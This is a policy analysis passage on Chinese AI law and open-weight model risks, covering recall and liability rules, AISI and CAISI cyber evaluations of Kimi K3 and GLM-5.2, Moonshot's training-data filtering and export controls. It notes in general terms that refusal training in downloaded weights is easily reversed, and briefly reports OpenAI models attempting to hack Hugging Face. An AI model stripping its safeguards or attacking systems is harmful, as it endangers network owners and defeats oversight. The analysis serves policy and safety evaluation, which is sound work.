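Version 1.0 has a procedure for faults found after launch. Under Article 34, in DigiChina's translation, a provider that finds a security defect must tell the developer, who must evaluate it immediately. If the defect arose during development, the developer must notify the other providers and "suspend or take down" the product or service until it is fixed. The other providers must then control the risk on their side.

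This works for a hosted chatbot, which the company can switch off. The developer of a downloadable model can only delete the files from its own page. Existing copies keep working, other people may have uploaded them elsewhere, and the developer usually has no list of users to notify. Deleting the files might even satisfy a literal reading of Article 34, although the faulty model would still be in use.

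Later versions do not appear to resolve this conflict. Kazeeva finds that version 3.0 changed only the numbering of version 2.0's open-source provisions, and none of the open-source provisions Kazeeva describes deals with recall. Kazeeva does not discuss the general takedown duty, so its wording may have changed since version 1.0.

### Gaps in the liability rule

Kazeeva also quotes the liability rule, Article 83 of version 3.0, which is more precise than Zhou's summary. People who give away code modules needed for AI development bear no legal liability if they clearly disclose what the modules do and what risks they carry. For those who give away AI more generally, liability "may be mitigated or waived" if they show that they have a compliance framework that meets national standards and have taken matching safety measures.

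The second rule gives developers a reason to do safety work before release, but its value depends on what the standards require. No open developer could meet a standard that required them to be able to withdraw a model after release. If the standards required only testing and documentation, a developer could comply fully, release a model that later proved dangerous, and perhaps owe the victims nothing. The victims would have to pursue whoever misused the model, who might be anonymous or abroad.

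The rule on code modules is more generous. It would protect a volunteer who publishes a program that removes duplicate text, but it might also protect someone who publishes a tool that strips a model's safeguards, as long as they describe it honestly. A court could still decide that such a tool is not "necessary for AI development". Neither rule has a capability limit.

### Why safeguards weaken after release

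A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, block harmful requests, ban users and repair safeguards that someone has defeated. These measures depend on controlling access to the model, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. This training remains in the downloaded weights, but users can often reverse it easily.

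AISI's testers found that safeguards barely hindered their work with recent open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a slightly kinder verdict on one of them in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), calling its performance on safeguards and security mixed. (Z.ai is the newer name of Zhipu.)

Openness also has safety benefits. Organisations can run a model without sending their data to its developer, and researchers can do safety work that requires the weights. Outsiders can also find faults, as Fu argued, but a fix reaches only those who download it, and an attacker can keep the old version. Defenders can use open models too. When OpenAI models tried to hack into Hugging Face in July 2026, the site used open-weight models to help fend them off, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

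The danger depends on how capable open models are. AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and in simulated attacks on whole networks. The open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Defenders therefore have only a few months to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

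Open models were also cheaper to run. One long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### The British and American tests of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company published the model's weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of test.

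The first, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each vulnerability into an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The score reflects how far the model gets, from triggering a crash to running an attacker's code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

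The other test simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Real networks may be harder to attack, because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

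The scores probably understate how useful Kimi K3 is to an attacker compared with American models. The testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are active in the public versions. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

Kimi K3's size limits who can run it. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the world's largest open model at launch, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Few individuals could afford the hardware, but a state or a well-funded criminal group could. When Moonshot released the weights, it also published tools for running AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026).

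### Moonshot's changes to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot took more care with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. The company removed cyberattack material from the training data, which cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%.

InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) ("So as Not to Arm Hackers"), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters story, explains that the 90.5% figure comes from a version without the safety measures. Moonshot also removed hacking exercises from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. It wanted to keep the model's general coding skills but said it aimed to avoid releasing weights that would raise the upper limit of hacking ability.

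Filtering suits open release better than refusal training does, because a user cannot unlock a skill that the model never learned, though someone with enough data and computing power could still teach it. But here filtering lowered the score by only 9.5 percentage points, and the finished model still scored 48 points higher than its predecessor. General coding ability is useful for hacking, so a company probably cannot remove all the danger without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

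Moonshot argues that open weights can also improve security by letting more organisations check their own software. It published the weights on 4 November, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The company filtered the data voluntarily, but under Article 83 a national standard could make such filtering a condition of liability relief.

### Zhou's proposals for foundation models

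Zhou set out a broader safety programme in *人工智能基础模型安全风险的平台治理* (2024) ("Platform Governance of Safety Risks in AI Foundation Models"). Zhou argues that the companies that package foundation models and offer them to users and other developers should take the lead on safety, because they know their models best, can respond faster than regulators and can fix problems early. Every product built on one of these models also inherits its defects.

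Zhou does not trust the companies to do this unprompted. They act against risks that threaten their profits, such as illegal content and privacy leaks, but may ignore subtle bias that few customers notice. Testing takes a lot of computing power, and ethical principles are often too vague to apply. Zhou therefore proposes several outside pressures and incentives:

- turning the essential ethical principles into legal duties and technical standards;
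- clear rules on who is liable when AI causes harm;
- independent audits that examine actual safety and publish their results;
- tax relief for safety spending that meets national standards, with penalties for false disclosure.

The article also recommends that model developers give full and accurate information to the companies building on their models, and encourages exercises in which testers act as attackers.

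Some of this fits the open-source exemption well. Article 83 also rewards safety work that meets national standards, and an audit before release could give a developer the proof it needs. Companies that build on an open model could use the developer's risk information even if they never had contact with the developer.

But Zhou relies on these companies mainly because they can adjust their own models, and open developers cannot adjust copies that others have downloaded. Most of the work to reduce risks then has to happen before release, although Zhou warns that developers cannot foresee all of a model's risks at that stage. The exemption would also weaken one of the outside pressures that Zhou considers necessary, since a developer with little liability has less to lose by neglecting a risk that does not affect its business.

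It would be better to limit the relief for powerful models to developers that pass an independent audit before release. Zhou's article recommends audits and standards but does not tie them to open release in this way.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

So far, the government has dealt with open-source risks mainly through guidance. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. According to CADE's *China releases version 2.0 of AI security governance framework* (2025), this version refines the 2024 risk categories, introduces graded risk levels and updates the preventive measures. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the framework also gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life.

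*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the framework as a standards roadmap and interprets it as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control over AI. If the resulting standards covered misuse testing, they could determine what an open-source developer must do to qualify for relief under Article 83. The framework covers the whole life of a system, but it still has the recall problem because the developer of an open model does not control the later stages.

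### Export controls

In July 2026, Reuters reported talks on limiting overseas access to China's top AI models. Such limits would be hard to enforce on openly released models, since anyone who downloads one in China can pass it on abroad.

On 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published the proposal as *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48"). The AI entries concern large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The announcement itself sets no threshold for a model's size or ability and leaves the exact scope to an annex.

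Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed export bans cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. InternetUA also reports a proposed ban on AI technology for generating and altering malware, and restrictions on tools that find vulnerabilities automatically. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules.

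The new list is only a proposal, and the ministries took comments on it until 15 November, but one part, a registration requirement, has been in force since 16 October. Exporters of the listed technologies must register before they transfer ownership abroad, license the technology for foreign use or come under foreign control, though the announcement does not require them to get approval. They must report the recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way, and it lasts until the revised list takes effect.

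The ministries exclude from the controls any technology that has "already" entered the public domain through open-sourcing or academic papers. Kimi K3's published weights should therefore be outside the controls, but it is less clear whether a new model would be. An open licence permits use abroad, so a strict official could treat the first release of a listed technology as an export that the company must register. On a more lenient reading, publication itself puts the technology in the public domain. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 19 days after the registration rule took effect, so the rule has not stopped open releases altogether.

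The proposal treats online services more leniently than technology transfers. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some digital services would fall outside the export rules for large models. The commerce ministry says the revision is routine and not aimed at any particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Export controls would do little about the misuse of open models, because they exclude published weights and do not apply to misuse within China.

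### Will China restrict open models?

Few commentators have discussed how the Model AI Law itself treats these risks. The DigiChina forum discussed version 1.0, which had no open-source exemption. Kazeeva criticises the later versions for leaving terms such as "free and open-source" and "certain code modules" unclear, but focuses mainly on their incentives. Most of the debate is about government policy on open models in general.

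Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance openness against security. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, which some observers took as a firm commitment to open-weight models. Webster points out that Xi also called for stronger risk awareness and for keeping AI secure and controllable. The government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so Webster infers that officials did not consider the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 unacceptable.

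Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds. China closely monitors its internet, the models' weights contain some political restrictions, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity. Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is more likely to do so.

Mark Witzke, who researches technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China may eventually find some models too dangerous to release, especially in open form. Witzke compared such models to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company initially restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. He expects Beijing to reconsider as open models approach that level of cyber and biological risk.

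Webster and Witzke both think more dangerous capabilities could lead to restrictions. Kimi K3 was still well below the strongest American models in July, which may help explain why officials allowed its release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was also released, despite its much higher hacking score.
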